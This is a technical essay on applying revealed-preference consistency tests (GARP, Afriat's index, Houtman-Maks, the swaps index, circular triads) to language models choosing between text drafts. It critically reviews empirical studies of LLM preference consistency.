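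Forges and Iehlé modify the axiom instead in *Afriat's Theorem for Indivisible Goods* (2013). In their version, a passed-over bundle counts as strictly worse only if the buyer could have afforded it plus one more unit of every good. They prove that purchases satisfy this weaker axiom exactly when they fit some utility function that rises when the amount of every good rises. The buyer's choices satisfy it at both sets of prices above. A stricter version adds only one unit of the cheapest good, and the buyer's choices satisfy it at the first set of prices but violate it at the second.

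The indices also assume that buyers spend their whole budget, which may be impossible when goods are sold in whole units. If a buyer spent 10 and had 1 left that could buy nothing, the budget was 11, and the buyer could afford more bundles than the researcher thinks. Forges and Iehlé therefore also run their test with enlarged budgets, which makes it harder to pass, whereas Afriat's index shrinks budgets to make GARP easier to pass. *Revealed preference theory for finite choice sets* (Cosaert and Demuynck, 2013) describes an experiment by Mattei in which 100 business students divided budgets among eight goods, with a computer to warn them if they left money unspent. Even so, 47 spent less than 99% of the budget and six spent less than 90%. When a model picks one draft, it isn't clear what spending the whole budget would mean.

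### How Afriat's theorem comes apart

With ordinary budgets, purchases that fit any utility function of the usual kind also fit a concave and strictly increasing one. Cosaert and Demuynck show that this stops being true when each menu is a finite list of bundles. The researcher then has to decide whether to require concavity, and whether more of any single good must make a bundle better or only more of every good. Each combination has its own test, and the tests can give different results.

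Cosaert and Demuynck applied them to two earlier experiments. In one, 128 schoolchildren and undergraduates chose from 11 menus of chips and juice. In the other, 100 children chose from nine menus of grapes, mandarins and biscuits. The table shows how many people passed each test, with the pass rate of simulated random choosers in brackets:

| What the test requires | Chips and juice | Fruit and biscuits |
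| --- | --- | --- |
| More of every good at once is better | 83% (10%) | 71% (30%) |
| The same, with concavity | 72% (1%) | 55% (12%) |
| More of any good is better | 55% (0.5%) | 43% (7%) |
| The same, with concavity | 55% (0.5%) | 40% (7%) |
| GARP | 55% (0.5%) | 40% (3%) |

The children who chose fruit and biscuits look mostly consistent or mostly inconsistent depending on whether the researcher assumes that more is always better. Someone who likes one biscuit with each mandarin gains nothing from a second biscuit with the same mandarin, and only the looser tests allow for that.

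GARP remains the right test on finite menus that meet two conditions. First, all the bundles on a menu must lie on one budget line. Second, whenever a bundle from another menu would have been affordable, the menu must offer a bundle with at least as much of every good, and with more of some good if the other bundle would have left money over. The chips and juice menus meet these conditions, so the two tests in that column that treat more of any good as better agree exactly with GARP. The fruit and biscuit menus don't meet them. A menu of drafts can't meet them, because drafts don't have the prices and quantities that the conditions refer to.

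Cosaert and Demuynck consider Afriat's index less suited to finite menus and report the Houtman-Maks index instead. Their menus still contained goods that could be counted, but drafts have nothing to count, so the researcher must first define what would make one draft "more" than another.

### A dominance order for texts

In Afriat's theorem, prices show which bundles were available. They also show that some of these were strictly worse, because the buyer could have had the same things and more. Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2016), in *A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, separate these two roles. The menu shows what was available, and any dominance order can show what is strictly worse. A dominance order is a transitive ranking of some pairs of options that everyone would agree with, such as "at least as much of every good" for bundles or "better prizes are more likely" for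 lotteries.

Their condition is a form of GARP. It rules out any chain in which each option was picked over the next or dominates it, and the last strictly dominates the first. They prove that choices satisfy it exactly when some complete ordering fits the choices and agrees with the dominance order. The options can be anything, so the theorem applies to texts once someone supplies a dominance order.

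Adding an error to a reply plausibly makes it worse. Let A and B be two correct drafts, and let A* and B* be the same drafts with a wrong delivery date. Suppose a model chooses A* from a menu of A* and B, and then B* from a menu of B* and A. Its choices imply that A* ranks at least as high as B, and B* at least as high as A. But if the error makes each draft worse, B ranks above B*, and A above A*. No ordering, even one with ties, can satisfy all four rankings.

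Two menus are enough to show inconsistency here, and the researcher doesn't have to assume that the model strictly preferred each pick to what it turned down. A plain cycle, in which the model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, is weaker evidence, because a chooser indifferent between all three could produce it. The planted errors rule out indifference, as prices do for shoppers.

The same design can also test for approximate consistency. *A comprehensive revealed preference approach to approximate utility maximisation* (Dziewulski, 2021) studies people who pick any option whose utility is close enough to the best on the menu. Their choices can form cycles among options of nearly equal utility. But if a dominated option is always noticeably worse, picking A* when B was available shows that A* is better than B*, and picking B* when A was available shows the opposite. Near-ties can't explain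 that pair of choices. This approach replaces Afriat's fraction of the budget with a utility threshold, so it needs no costs. It does need a dominance order, because without one any set of choices is consistent with a large enough threshold.

Errors are still an imperfect substitute for prices. They let us rank a draft only against damaged versions of itself, so A and B remain unranked. The ranking also depends on the task, since a teacher who wants students to find a mistake will prefer the version that contains one. And a model may pick A* because it failed to notice the wrong date, in which case the contradiction is evidence of poor reading rather than unstable preferences. Buchanan and Foster found that models reliably reject dominated investment portfolios, but their prompts stated each portfolio's return and risk as two numbers, whereas a model comparing drafts has to notice a wrong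 date in 200 words of prose.

Length is easy to measure, but it doesn't work as a dominance order because more words are not always better. A ten-word reply may leave out how to return the goods, and few customers will finish one of a thousand words. If the best length is about 150 words, a longer reply is better up to that point and worse beyond it. A researcher who treated length as a dominance order would count every choice of 150 words over 600 as an error. Measuring distance from 150 words wouldn't fix the problem, because the best length also varies with the question. A chooser with a favourite length can still be perfectly consistent, since replies can be ranked by how close they are to that length.

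### When two texts are one option

A kilo of coffee is the same good in week 1 and week 2, but with texts the researcher has to decide which ones count as the same option. Suppose a model picks draft A over B, and later picks B over a paraphrase of A. If the paraphrase counts as the same option as A, the model has contradicted itself. If it counts as a third option, the choices are consistent with ranking A first, B second and the paraphrase last.

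Treating every wording as a separate option makes the test easier to pass, and impossible to fail once no text appears on more than one menu. This happens, for example, when a company has its model write three new drafts for each customer and pick one. No pick can then contradict another, so any record of picks fits an ordering.

Treating paraphrases as the same option makes contradictions possible again, but some of them may be false, because rewording a text can make it a different option. "We can't refund this" and "Unfortunately we are unable to offer a refund" have the same content, but a company that cares about tone has good reason to prefer one of them. GPT-3.5 became less consistent when the prompt reworded the prices of the same budgets, and it seems right to count that against the model, because the wording there only described the goods.

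Asking judges whether two texts are equivalent doesn't fully settle which texts count as the same option. Each of twenty small edits may leave a draft about as good as the version before it, while the first and last versions are clearly different. Equivalence judged pair by pair is therefore not transitive, so it doesn't divide texts neatly into options. The researcher has to decide which texts to group together, and should do so before seeing the choices, because grouping them afterwards can create or remove contradictions. This decision affects real results, since experiments have measured how models respond to the wording of options.

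### When nobody sees the menu

A language model usually writes its reply instead of picking one from a list. If that counts as a choice, the menu could be every text the model might have written. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of 200 tokens. On this view, a model that answers the same question twice in different words has made inconsistent choices, because each answer was available when it gave the other and each pick counts as a strict preference. Nearly every model that samples its words at random would quickly fail a consistency test.

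The menu could instead be the few replies that the model in some sense considered. But nobody has a list of those replies, so the researcher has to assume one, and that assumption determines the result, as it does with the cost c. For example, if the researcher assumes that the model considered only the reply it gave, every menu holds one text and no record can be inconsistent.

Researchers can create a known menu by having the model generate several candidate texts, saving them, and asking it to choose one. Many products already work this way internally. However, this method tests how the model chooses between finished texts, and a model could do that consistently even if its own writing varies from one attempt to the next.

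### What remains is a test without a score

A defender of revealed preference can fairly reply that most of these problems affect the score rather than the test. Richter's congruence condition refers only to menus and picks, so it doesn't require costs, an origin, divisible goods or any assumption about whether longer replies are better. A cycle still rules out any single strict ordering of the drafts.

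GARP uses only part of the information in prices. Forges and Iehlé note that researchers can write it as a table of signs. For each observation and each bundle chosen in another observation, the table records whether the bundle was out of reach, just affordable or affordable with money to spare. The amounts don't affect whether the choices pass or fail. They matter only for Afriat's index, which measures how far the budgets must shrink for the choices to pass, and shrinking a budget has no meaning for texts.

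The defence is right about costs, but congruence still requires a known menu, a rule for when two texts are the same option, and a reason to treat each pick as strict. Nishimura and colleagues recommend treating picks as strict when no dominance order is available, or when the observer has grounds to think that the rejected options were worse. A forced choice between two nearly equal drafts gives no such grounds. Adding drafts with planted errors helps, and Nishimura and colleagues extend congruence to use a dominance order as well.

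The ordinal test could already show whether models trained by some newer methods make contradictory choices. Many developers train models on human comparisons by fitting one score to each answer, which assumes that preferences contain no cycles. The newer methods drop that assumption, and according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, no study had yet applied GARP to the models they produce. If the models are choosing between texts, congruence is the version of the test to run, though it would not show how many contradictions their choices contain.

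## Attempts to supply the missing prices

To measure how badly a model's choices among drafts contradict each other, researchers need a scale to use in place of prices. They can build trade-offs into the questions, assign costs to the options, or count how often the model picks one option over another.

### Surveys with a budget

Instead of offering finished drafts, the company could ask the model how formal and how detailed a reply should be, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The two numbers should have to add up to a fixed total, such as 9, so that each extra point of detail means one point less of formality. Without that limit, an answer such as 7 and 6 doesn't show how the model trades one quality against the other. Repeating the question with different exchange rates between the two produces a record much like that of a shopper's purchases at different prices.

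*Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (Seror, 2026) develops this idea for surveys of people. In each round, every question has a price, and the respondent must give answers whose total cost equals a fixed budget.

Survey answers differ from groceries in one important way, which is that more isn't always better. Someone whose ideal answer is (7, 6) doesn't want (10, 10). A budget that starts from (0, 0) shows only how the respondent trades one increase against another, so Seror starts budgets from different corners of the scale. With both prices at 1, three rounds for this respondent might look like this:

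| Starting corner | What the budget pays for | Constraint on answers a and b | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | raising both answers, 9 points in all | a + b = 9 | (5, 4) |
| (10, 0) | lowering a and raising b, 5 points in all | (10 − a) + b = 5 | (9, 4) |
| (10, 10) | lowering both answers, 3 points in all | (10 − a) + (10 − b) = 3 | (9, 8) |

In every row the ideal lies a little further from the corner than the budget can reach.

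Each choice limits where the ideal can be. In the first round, the respondent chose (5, 4). If the ideal were higher on one question and lower on the other, the respondent could have moved along the line towards it. So the ideal must be higher on both questions or lower on both. Together, the three choices place it between 5 and 9 on the first question and between 4 and 8 on the second, apart from some borderline cases. For any candidate ideal, Seror then turns each constraint to face it and checks for cycles, as in a test of GARP.

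Seror proves a version of Afriat's theorem for respondents with an ideal point, but here too, a respondent who likes all answers equally satisfies it whatever they choose. The useful version also requires utility to rise towards the ideal at each observed choice, which replaces the assumption that "more is better".

Afriat's index is harder to adapt. A shopper's budgets all shrink towards the same point, the empty basket, but in the table the first budget would shrink towards (0, 0) and the third towards (10, 10). Seror adds that the index assumes that more is better, which is false when the ideal is in the middle of the scale. The 2026 paper therefore uses the Houtman-Maks index, which here is the largest share of rounds that fit a common ideal point.

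The 469 respondents, all French adults, answered two questions about policy priorities in 19 rounds, each with a different constraint. Their average score was 0.82, or between 15 and 16 of the 19 rounds. For the median respondent, the best-fitting ideals covered less than 1% of the possible answers. That is very precise, although for 35% of respondents the ideals fell into separate regions.

Random answers never got a perfect score in Seror's simulations, but this doesn't show how far 0.82 is above a typical random score. The budgets also depended on each respondent's unconstrained answer, so respondents with different opinions took different tests.

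### Thirty-nine models and five moral questions

*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) applied the method to language models earlier. It gave 39 models five statements to rate from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One was that withholding the truth is acceptable if it prevents emotional harm, and another was that machines may make moral decisions alone if they are more efficient. Each model answered once freely and then 160 times under a constraint. The constraints combined the 32 corners of the answer space, where every rating is 0 or 5, with five price lists at each corner. Each list made one statement twice as expensive as the others, and the answers had to cost 12 in total.

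Models often made arithmetic mistakes when they had to construct an affordable answer. Seror therefore had them choose from lists of 100 affordable answers drawn at random. The study scored the choices with Afriat's index, which can be used here if each budget shrinks towards its own corner. It then compared each model's score with the scores of 1,000 simulated records of random picks from the same lists.

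Seven of the 39 models, including Claude 3 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and a preview version of GPT-4, scored higher than at least 95% of the random records. If all 39 had answered at random, about two would have scored that high, so at least some were probably not choosing at random.

The published scores are too low to support Seror's conclusion that these models behave as if guided by approximately stable moral preferences. They run from 0.167 to 0.417, and a typical random record scored about 0.31, judging by the models that landed in the middle of the random distribution. Even the best model, though it did better than that, was far from consistent, because the budgets had to shrink by 58% before its contradictions disappeared.

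The pattern of passes and failures is also odd. Llama 3.2 1B passed with 0.333, while Llama 3.1 405B, which is about 400 times larger, failed with 0.231. For five models, at least 95% of the random records scored as high or higher. Mixtral 8x22B seems to appear twice, through two providers, passing with 0.385 and failing with 0.316.

As in the multiple-choice budget tasks, the lists may have caused some of the low scores, which Seror acknowledges. Each constraint is met by 521 whole-number answers, so a list of 100 leaves out the model's preferred answer about four times in five. The random records come from the same lists, so comparing the model's scores with theirs partly allows for the problem, but the scores themselves are hard to interpret.

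Some rounds also seem to have been scored differently from the description. Prices and answers are whole numbers and every option costs 12, so the index should be a multiple of 1/12. Seror sometimes switched a round to the opposite corner, from which the same option costs 18, so multiples of 1/18 are possible too. Scores of 0.417 and 0.333 fit this, but 0.400 and 0.385 don't. The comparison with random choices could still be sound if those choices were scored the same way.

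Seror also estimated ideal answers for the seven models that passed. These answers all lie between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the middle of the scale, and Seror interprets them as neutral moral stances. But largely random choices would also average out near the middle, because the corners surround it evenly. Llama 3.2 1B answered 0 to all five questions when unconstrained, yet its estimated ideals are between 2.2 and 2.8. Seror suggests self-censorship in the unconstrained answers as a possible explanation, but noise in the constrained ones is at least as likely.

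Seror warns that survey answers may not carry over to what a model does or advises, and that small changes to the prompt might alter them. Some models' responses described the selection as random, and other models picked Option 1 throughout. The study took place in October 2024, so it provides little evidence about the models of late 2026. It would be worth repeating with those models, especially because models that no longer make arithmetic mistakes could choose from the whole budget instead of a list.

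Even a good score would describe trade-offs between points on scales, which is quite different from choosing between texts. A company could use the method to learn how a model trades formality against detail. But two drafts that both rate 7 for formality and 6 for detail can differ in whether they apologise, and the survey provides no way to assign a price to that difference.

### Paying for a change of mind

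Another approach keeps the texts unchanged and attaches payments to them. If a model picks draft A over draft B, the experimenter adds a payment to B and raises it until the model switches. That payment is the compensation for taking B instead of A. If the model's answers vary, the natural definition of the compensation is the payment at which the model picks each draft half the time.

The compensation needed to reverse a model's choices would measure the size of its contradictions in money. Suppose a model picks draft A over B, B over C and C over A, and reversing these choices takes payments of 5, 2 and 3. If the value of a payment simply adds to the value of a draft, the three differences should sum to zero around the cycle, but they sum to 10. Ignoring differences of 2 or less would remove the cycle, much as lowering e does for a shopper. These amounts come from the model, unlike the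 invented costs in the last section.

The method works only if the payment affects the model's choices. A person can spend 5 euros, but it isn't clear what a language model gains from a prompt stating that option B comes with 5 euros. If the stated payment has no effect on the model, no amount will reverse its choice.

Researchers can avoid this by having the model decide for someone who does care about money. Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, told six models that they were assistants deciding for a user. In one scenario the user could wait longer for an appointment in exchange for a refund. The researchers offered 100 amounts between €0.10 and €1,000, fitted a curve to the yes and no answers, and took the amount at which the model accepted half the time as the price of the inconvenience. For an hour's wait, the prices under three versions of the prompt were:

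| Model | Original prompt | User asks in the first person | Model reasons before answering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €1.19 | under €0.10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €0.92 | €0.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | €1.82 | €4.41 | €1.51 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €2.49 | €3.23 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.93 | €0.55 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €6.74 | €10.50 |

Most of these prices are too unstable to serve as a unit of measurement. Putting the request in the first person roughly halved the price for GPT-4o and multiplied it by six for Gemini. Llama's price barely changed in the table, but it rose from under one euro to more than a thousand when the prompt was in Chinese.

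An amount counts as a model's compensation only if the model also accepts every larger amount. Cedro and colleagues found that some models broke this rule at round numbers. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, tended to refuse €10, €100 and €1,000 for waiting but accept nearby amounts. Most of the models also undervalued or refused money that came with no inconvenience, and when asked why, they often called the offer suspicious. Mixtral refused any payment for a painful shock at half the user's tolerance, so that choice has no finite compensation.

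These models are old, and newer ones may behave better, but the price would still measure the value a model places on a user's time. A company could reasonably want that number for an assistant that books appointments. To use that number for drafts, the company would have to ask how large a discount would make the worse draft acceptable to the customer.

Experimenters can also vary prices along with other features and use a statistical model to estimate how much money each feature is worth. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) fits a multinomial logit model, a form of Luce's rule in which an option's strength depends on a weighted sum of its features. If a view adds 0.6 to the sum and each extra euro subtracts 0.02, the view is worth 0.6/0.02 = €30. Larger language models mostly gave economically coherent results, but they could also give incoherent ones. With smaller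 models, either the order of the options strongly influenced the choices or the fitted logit model explained little. The ratio can still be calculated when the logit model fits poorly, but it doesn't mean much.

### Coins, work and the option to refuse

Pricing the model's own activity is harder. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) placed three Claude models in a virtual building with four rooms of letters to answer. One room held letters on the model's favourite topics, and the other three held coding problems, repetitive tasks and insulting messages. In one condition, the model received 200 coins, and entry cost 20 coins for the favourite topics, 10 for coding or repetitive work and 2 for the insults. In another, the model started with no coins and earned 2 for the favourite topics, 10 for coding or repetitive work and 20 for the insults.

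The 200 coins buy ten visits to the favourite room or a hundred to the insulting one. Tagliabue and Dung used only one list of entry prices, and a single list can't produce a contradiction. With several lists, this would be a real budget experiment in which the goods were kinds of conversation, and GARP could apply to the visits. The purpose of the coins is also unclear in the condition with rewards, since the description includes no way for the model to spend them. Entering the insulting room for 20 coins may reflect a preference for coins or an assumption that collecting them is the aim of the game.

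Work seems a more promising price because the model actually has to do it, and researchers can count the tokens it produces. But models don't always avoid work. Wang and colleagues had models choose between a shorter and a longer version of a task and then do it. The models chose the shorter version less often when the task was creative. If a model prefers to write more metaphors, ten extra ones are a reward, and the price has the wrong sign.

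*Social Priors* (2026) addresses a different gap, the lack of a natural zero. The study has models choose between tasks that they must then perform, but also lets them opt out, and sets the utility of opting out to zero. A task with a positive score is then one that the model prefers to doing nothing. An option to send no reply could do the same for a menu of drafts. It would show which drafts the model prefers to sending nothing, but it would not measure the loss from an inconsistent choice between two drafts, because the scale would still lack a unit.

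People can put prices on texts directly. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) collected more than 25,000 judgments of how much a person would pay to replace one chatbot reply with another. For example, replacing a reply that contained only a spreadsheet error with one that listed some common data structures was rated at 6.34, while replacing a correct explanation of the term "nuclear family" with a more informative one was rated at 0.13. Nobody actually paid, and the researchers rescaled the answers so they could be compared across people.

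These amounts are useful for measuring how much a model's mistakes matter to people, but they don't measure consistency. A model that always preferred the worse reply would accumulate a very large total without ever contradicting itself.

### Using the model's hesitation

The cheapest substitute for prices is already in the data. A model that picks A over B in 90% of repeated trials seems to have a firmer preference than one that does so in 55%. Suppose a model's choices form this cycle:

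| Pair | Share of trials | Margin above one half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| B over C | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| C over A | 0.55 | 0.05 |

If we ignore margins of 0.05 or less, the preference for C over A disappears and the other two preferences fit the ordering A, B, C. If we ignore only smaller margins, the cycle remains. The threshold for this record is therefore 0.05.

The calculation works like that of Afriat's index, with margins in place of missed savings. Each cycle breaks at its smallest margin, and the largest of these margins across all cycles determines the threshold. The best threshold is 0, so the threshold corresponds to 1 minus Afriat's index.

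Varian's index has a parallel too. Instead of applying one threshold to every pair, we can look for the ordering that overrides the smallest total margin. For the cycle above, the total is again 0.05. If the model also had a separate cycle with margins of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.04, the threshold would stay at 0.05 but the total would rise to 0.09. (Each pair contains only one comparison, so adjusting a choice and deleting a comparison are the same thing, and the minimum cost index is an equally close relative.)

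The two measures also differ in how hard they are to compute, as Afriat's and Varian's indices do. A binary search finds the threshold quickly, while finding the smallest total is a weighted version of the network problem that Shiozawa used to prove that computing the minimum cost index is NP-hard.

This is only an analogy, because a shop sets its prices without regard to how sure the buyer is, while the margins come from the model itself. A less decisive model therefore gets a better score. A model that picks the favourite in 51% of trials on every pair can have cycles throughout its choices and a threshold of only 0.01. A model with a single cycle that picks the favourite in 90% of trials on each pair in it has a threshold of 0.40. Dividing the total overridden margin by the sum of all margins helps, because the overridden share is then one third for a single cycle at either 51% or 90%.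 It is about 7% for the cycle in the table.

### Precedents in elections and random choice

Voting theorists have long studied the same structure. One majority may prefer A to B, another B to C and a third C to A. The margin of each victory is the number of votes by which one candidate beats the other. *Stable Voting and the Splitting of Cycles* (2025) traces the idea of using margins to resolve such cycles back to Condorcet, the eighteenth-century mathematician. Holliday and Pacuit turned it into a simple rule in *Split Cycle* (2020). The rule is to find the victory with the smallest margin in each cycle, then discard all of these victories. In a cycle with margins of 3, 1 and 5, for example, the victory by 1 is discarded. At least one candidate is always undefeated after this step.

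Split Cycle discards fewer preferences than a single threshold does. Suppose the model in the example also picks G over H in 53% of trials, and neither belongs to any cycle. A threshold of 0.05 would discard this preference, but Split Cycle keeps it. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) describes Split Cycle in a way that shows how close the two ideas are. Candidate x defeats candidate y if it wins by more than n, where n is the smallest number such that no cycle containing both consists entirely of victories by more than n. Using one n for all pairs, large enough to break every cycle, gives the counterpart of Afriat's index. However, Split Cycle is meant for choosing election winners, whereas Afriat's index measures consistency.

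A second precedent comes from theories of random choice, where a common question is whether majority preferences, those with a share above one half, are transitive. Buchanan and Foster test their portfolio choices this way, so they count a cycle that depends on a margin of 0.01 the same as one that depends on a margin of 0.40. Weighting by margins would distinguish the two cycles.

But the margin can be large even when little is at stake. Whitfill and Slocum compare a reply that fixes an obvious spelling mistake with one that corrects dangerous medical advice. People would choose the better reply nearly every time in both cases, so the frequencies would be almost the same. A company that weighted contradictions by margin would treat a typo in a draft as seriously as a wrong refund.

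### Sampling temperature changes the score

Frequencies also depend on a setting that the researcher controls. When a model answers with a single token, the odds of A against B are exp((u_A − u_B)/τ), where u_A and u_B are the model's scores for the two labels and τ is the temperature. Halving the temperature squares the odds. If the frequencies in the example came from a temperature of 1, the same model would give these results at other settings:

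| Temperature | A over B | B over C | C over A | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| close to 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The threshold ranges from almost zero to its maximum across the rows, even though the model's scores for the options and the cycle are the same in each. At temperatures near zero, every margin is 0.5, so the threshold shows only whether a cycle exists, which was also the problem with invented costs. The total overridden margin becomes half the number of reversed pairs. Thresholds measured at different temperatures are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

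Logarithms of the odds are a better choice. Buchanan and Foster show that a model's token choice is equivalent to adding random noise, scaled by the temperature, to fixed scores and picking the token with the highest total. The log odds are the difference in scores divided by the temperature, so multiplying them by the temperature recovers the difference. In the example, the three differences are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.20, and the weakest link is about 5% of their sum at any temperature. For closed models that return only their answers, these differences are hard to estimate at low temperatures, where the model almost always gives the same answer. The formula also fails if the model reasons before it answers, because the temperature then affects every token of the reasoning.

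Log odds still have no natural unit, and a difference of 0.20 may mean more in one model than in another. Buchanan and Foster could convert theirs into units of expected return, because they estimated how much each percentage point of return adds to a portfolio's score. Dividing by that estimate also cancels the temperature. Temperature cancels in the willingness to pay for a view too, because it rescales the weights on the view and on the price equally. Both conversions require an attribute that every option has and that changes an option's score at a steady rate. Two draft replies have no such attribute unless the experimenter adds one.

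## Counting deletions and reversals instead of money

A researcher can count mistakes even without a unit for their size. The Houtman-Maks index, which Martijn Houtman and J. A. H. Maks proposed in 1985, is the largest share of the observed choices that one ordering can explain. Suppose a model makes 100 choices between drafts. For any ordering of the drafts, the researcher can count the menus on which the model picked the highest-ranked draft. If the best ordering matches 93 of the choices, the index is 0.93, and the researcher would have to delete at least seven choices to make the record rationalisable. (Some papers report the share deleted, 0.07, instead.) The index is 0.9 for Alice, the buyer who departed from her usual preference in one of ten periods, and 0.5 for Bob, who did so in five.

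A deletion costs the same whether the model picked the second-best draft or the worst. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, proposed an index that tells these apart. Given an ordering, each choice costs one swap for every option on the menu that ranks above the pick. Picking the third-best draft costs two swaps, because the pick would have to change places with two drafts to reach the top. The swaps index is the lowest total that any ordering can achieve:

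swaps index = the minimum, over all orderings, of the number of better-ranked options passed over, summed over menus.

Apesteguia and Ballester weight each choice by how often it occurs, so their version is an average per choice. The totals below are easier to follow, and dividing them by the number of choices gives the average.

### Choices from pairs

When every menu is a pair, the two indices carry the same information, and so does a count that Patrick Slater proposed in 1961. Slater's count is the smallest number of choices a researcher would have to reverse to make them all fit one ordering. Computer scientists call finding this number the minimum feedback arc set problem. It is the network problem in Shiozawa's proof, with an arrow from each chosen option to the rejected one.

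The three counts agree when the data contain one choice from each pair. Under any fixed ordering, if the pick ranks higher than the alternative, there is nothing to delete or reverse, and the chooser passed over nothing better. If the pick ranks lower, it adds one to each count, as a deletion, a swap or a reversal. The three totals are therefore equal under every ordering, so their minimums are equal too. For example, if the best ordering of 50 texts fits 1,176 of the 1,225 choices, the Houtman-Maks index is 0.96, and the swaps index and Slater's count are both 49.

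When each choice is between two options, the Houtman-Maks index can't fall below 0.5. Any choice that contradicts an ordering fits the reverse ordering, so one of the two fits at least half of the choices. A score of 0.6 is therefore poor, since it is only 0.1 above this lower bound.

### Circular triads

The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith had suggested a different count in 1940. A circular triad is a cycle of three options. If the chooser has compared all pairs, the number of wins for each option is enough to count the circular triads. In any triad that isn't circular, exactly one option beats both of the others. An option with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 triads, so for n options:

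circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum of w(w − 1)/2 over all options.

If a model's choices among five texts follow the order A to E, except that it picks E over A, the wins are 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, and the formula gives 10 − 7 = 3 circular triads. Each contains A, E and one of the texts between them. If the only exception is instead that the model picks C over A, the wins are 3, 3, 3, 1 and 0, and there is 10 − 9 = 1 circular triad. In both cases, reversing one choice makes the model's choices consistent.

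A single reversal between texts k places apart creates k − 1 circular triads, so worse mistakes add more to the triad count. Apesteguia and Ballester designed the swaps index to measure severity, but it doesn't do so on pairs because it counts only the better texts on the menu. B, C and D were not on the menu when the model picked E over A, so the index counts only A.

With six texts, one record can have more circular triads than another but need fewer reversals. A model that picks E over A and otherwise follows the order has three circular triads and needs one reversal. A model that picks C over A and F over D has two circular triads and needs two reversals, because the triads share no pair. Counting reversals is better for a company that wants to know how many answers went wrong. Triads matter more if the company runs knockouts between three drafts, because the order of the matches decides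 the winner in every circular triad.

The largest possible number of circular triads among n texts is (n³ − n)/24 when n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 when n is even, so five texts can have at most five. Kendall and Babington Smith divided the number of circular triads by this maximum and subtracted the result from 1. This gives 0.4 for the model that picked E over A and 0.8 for the one that picked C over A.

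The maximum also matters for interpreting studies such as *Utility Engineering*, which report the share of triads that are circular. Fifty texts form 19,600 triads, of which at most 5,200, or about 27%, can be circular. A share of 5% is therefore almost a fifth of the maximum.

If the model has compared every pair, any cycle in its choices implies a circular triad, so counting triads is enough to detect cycles. Suppose it picks A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A. If it picks C over A, then A, B and C form a circular triad. If it picks A over C, then A, C and D form one. But if a researcher saves money by asking about only some of the pairs, and leaves out both A with C and B with D, the data can contain this cycle of four without any circular triad.

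### Menus of more than two

The number of deletions and the swaps index can differ when menus contain more than two texts. Suppose that a model picks text A over B, B over C and A over C, and then picks B from the menu of all three. Deleting the last choice makes the record rationalisable, so one deletion is enough. Under the ordering A, B, C, the model passed over one better text, A, when it made that choice. No other ordering gives a lower total, so the swaps index is also 1.

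Now suppose that the model picks C from the full menu instead. One deletion is still enough, but the swaps index is 2, because the model passed over two texts that rank above C in the ordering A, B, C. Moving C to the top of the ordering wouldn't lower the index, because the two pairs in which the model rejected C would then require one swap each.

| Record | Choices to delete | Swaps index | Circular triads |
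| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five texts, pairs only, E picked over A | 1 of 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Five texts, pairs only, C picked over A | 1 of 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Three texts, pairs in order, B picked from all three | 1 of 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Three texts, pairs in order, C picked from all three | 1 of 4 | 2 | 0 |

The triad count and Slater's count are zero in the last two rows because they use only the pairs, so neither can detect menu dependence.

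The third row also shows that there can be more than one best ordering. The ordering B, A, C also requires one deletion and one swap, since it fits the choice from the full menu but contradicts the choice between A and B instead. Neither index identifies which of the two choices was the mistake. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that such ties almost never occur when choice frequencies can take any value. When each menu appears only once, ties are possible but become rare as the number of options grows.

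### Seven axioms for the swaps index

Apesteguia and Ballester derive the swaps index from requirements that an index of inconsistency might reasonably meet. They treat a record as a list of how often the chooser faced each menu and picked each option from it.

| Axiom | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Continuity | A small change in the frequencies changes the score only slightly. |
| Rationality | The score is zero exactly when one ordering explains every choice. |
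| Concavity | Mixing two records never gives a score below the weighted average of their separate scores. |
| Piecewise linearity | The possible records fall into groups, one for each ordering, and within a group the score of a mixture equals the weighted average. |
| Ordinal consistency | The cost of a rare mistake doesn't depend on how options outside the menu rank. |
| Disjoint composition | Rarely picking x from a large menu costs as much as picking it from two smaller menus that together make up the large one and share only x. |
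| Neutrality | Renaming the options leaves the score unchanged. |

They prove that an index satisfies all seven axioms if and only if it is the swaps index multiplied by a positive constant. The Houtman-Maks loss (the share of observations deleted) satisfies every axiom except disjoint composition.

Here the continuity axiom concerns small changes in how often each choice occurs, not in prices or quantities, so the Houtman-Maks index satisfies it even though it fails continuity on budget data. If a model makes a contradictory choice 0.1% of the time, its Houtman-Maks loss is at most 0.001. Afriat's index fails this version of continuity because it depends on the worst cycle, however rarely the model makes the choices in it.

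Whether to count deletions or swaps therefore depends on whether one accepts disjoint composition. Under this axiom, picking C from A, B and C must count as much as picking C over A and C over B in two separate choices. Both cases count as two swaps, but the single choice is one deletion and the pair is two. Apesteguia and Ballester defend the axiom by pointing out that economists normally judge welfare by comparing two options at a time, so a measure of lost welfare should break down into such comparisons.

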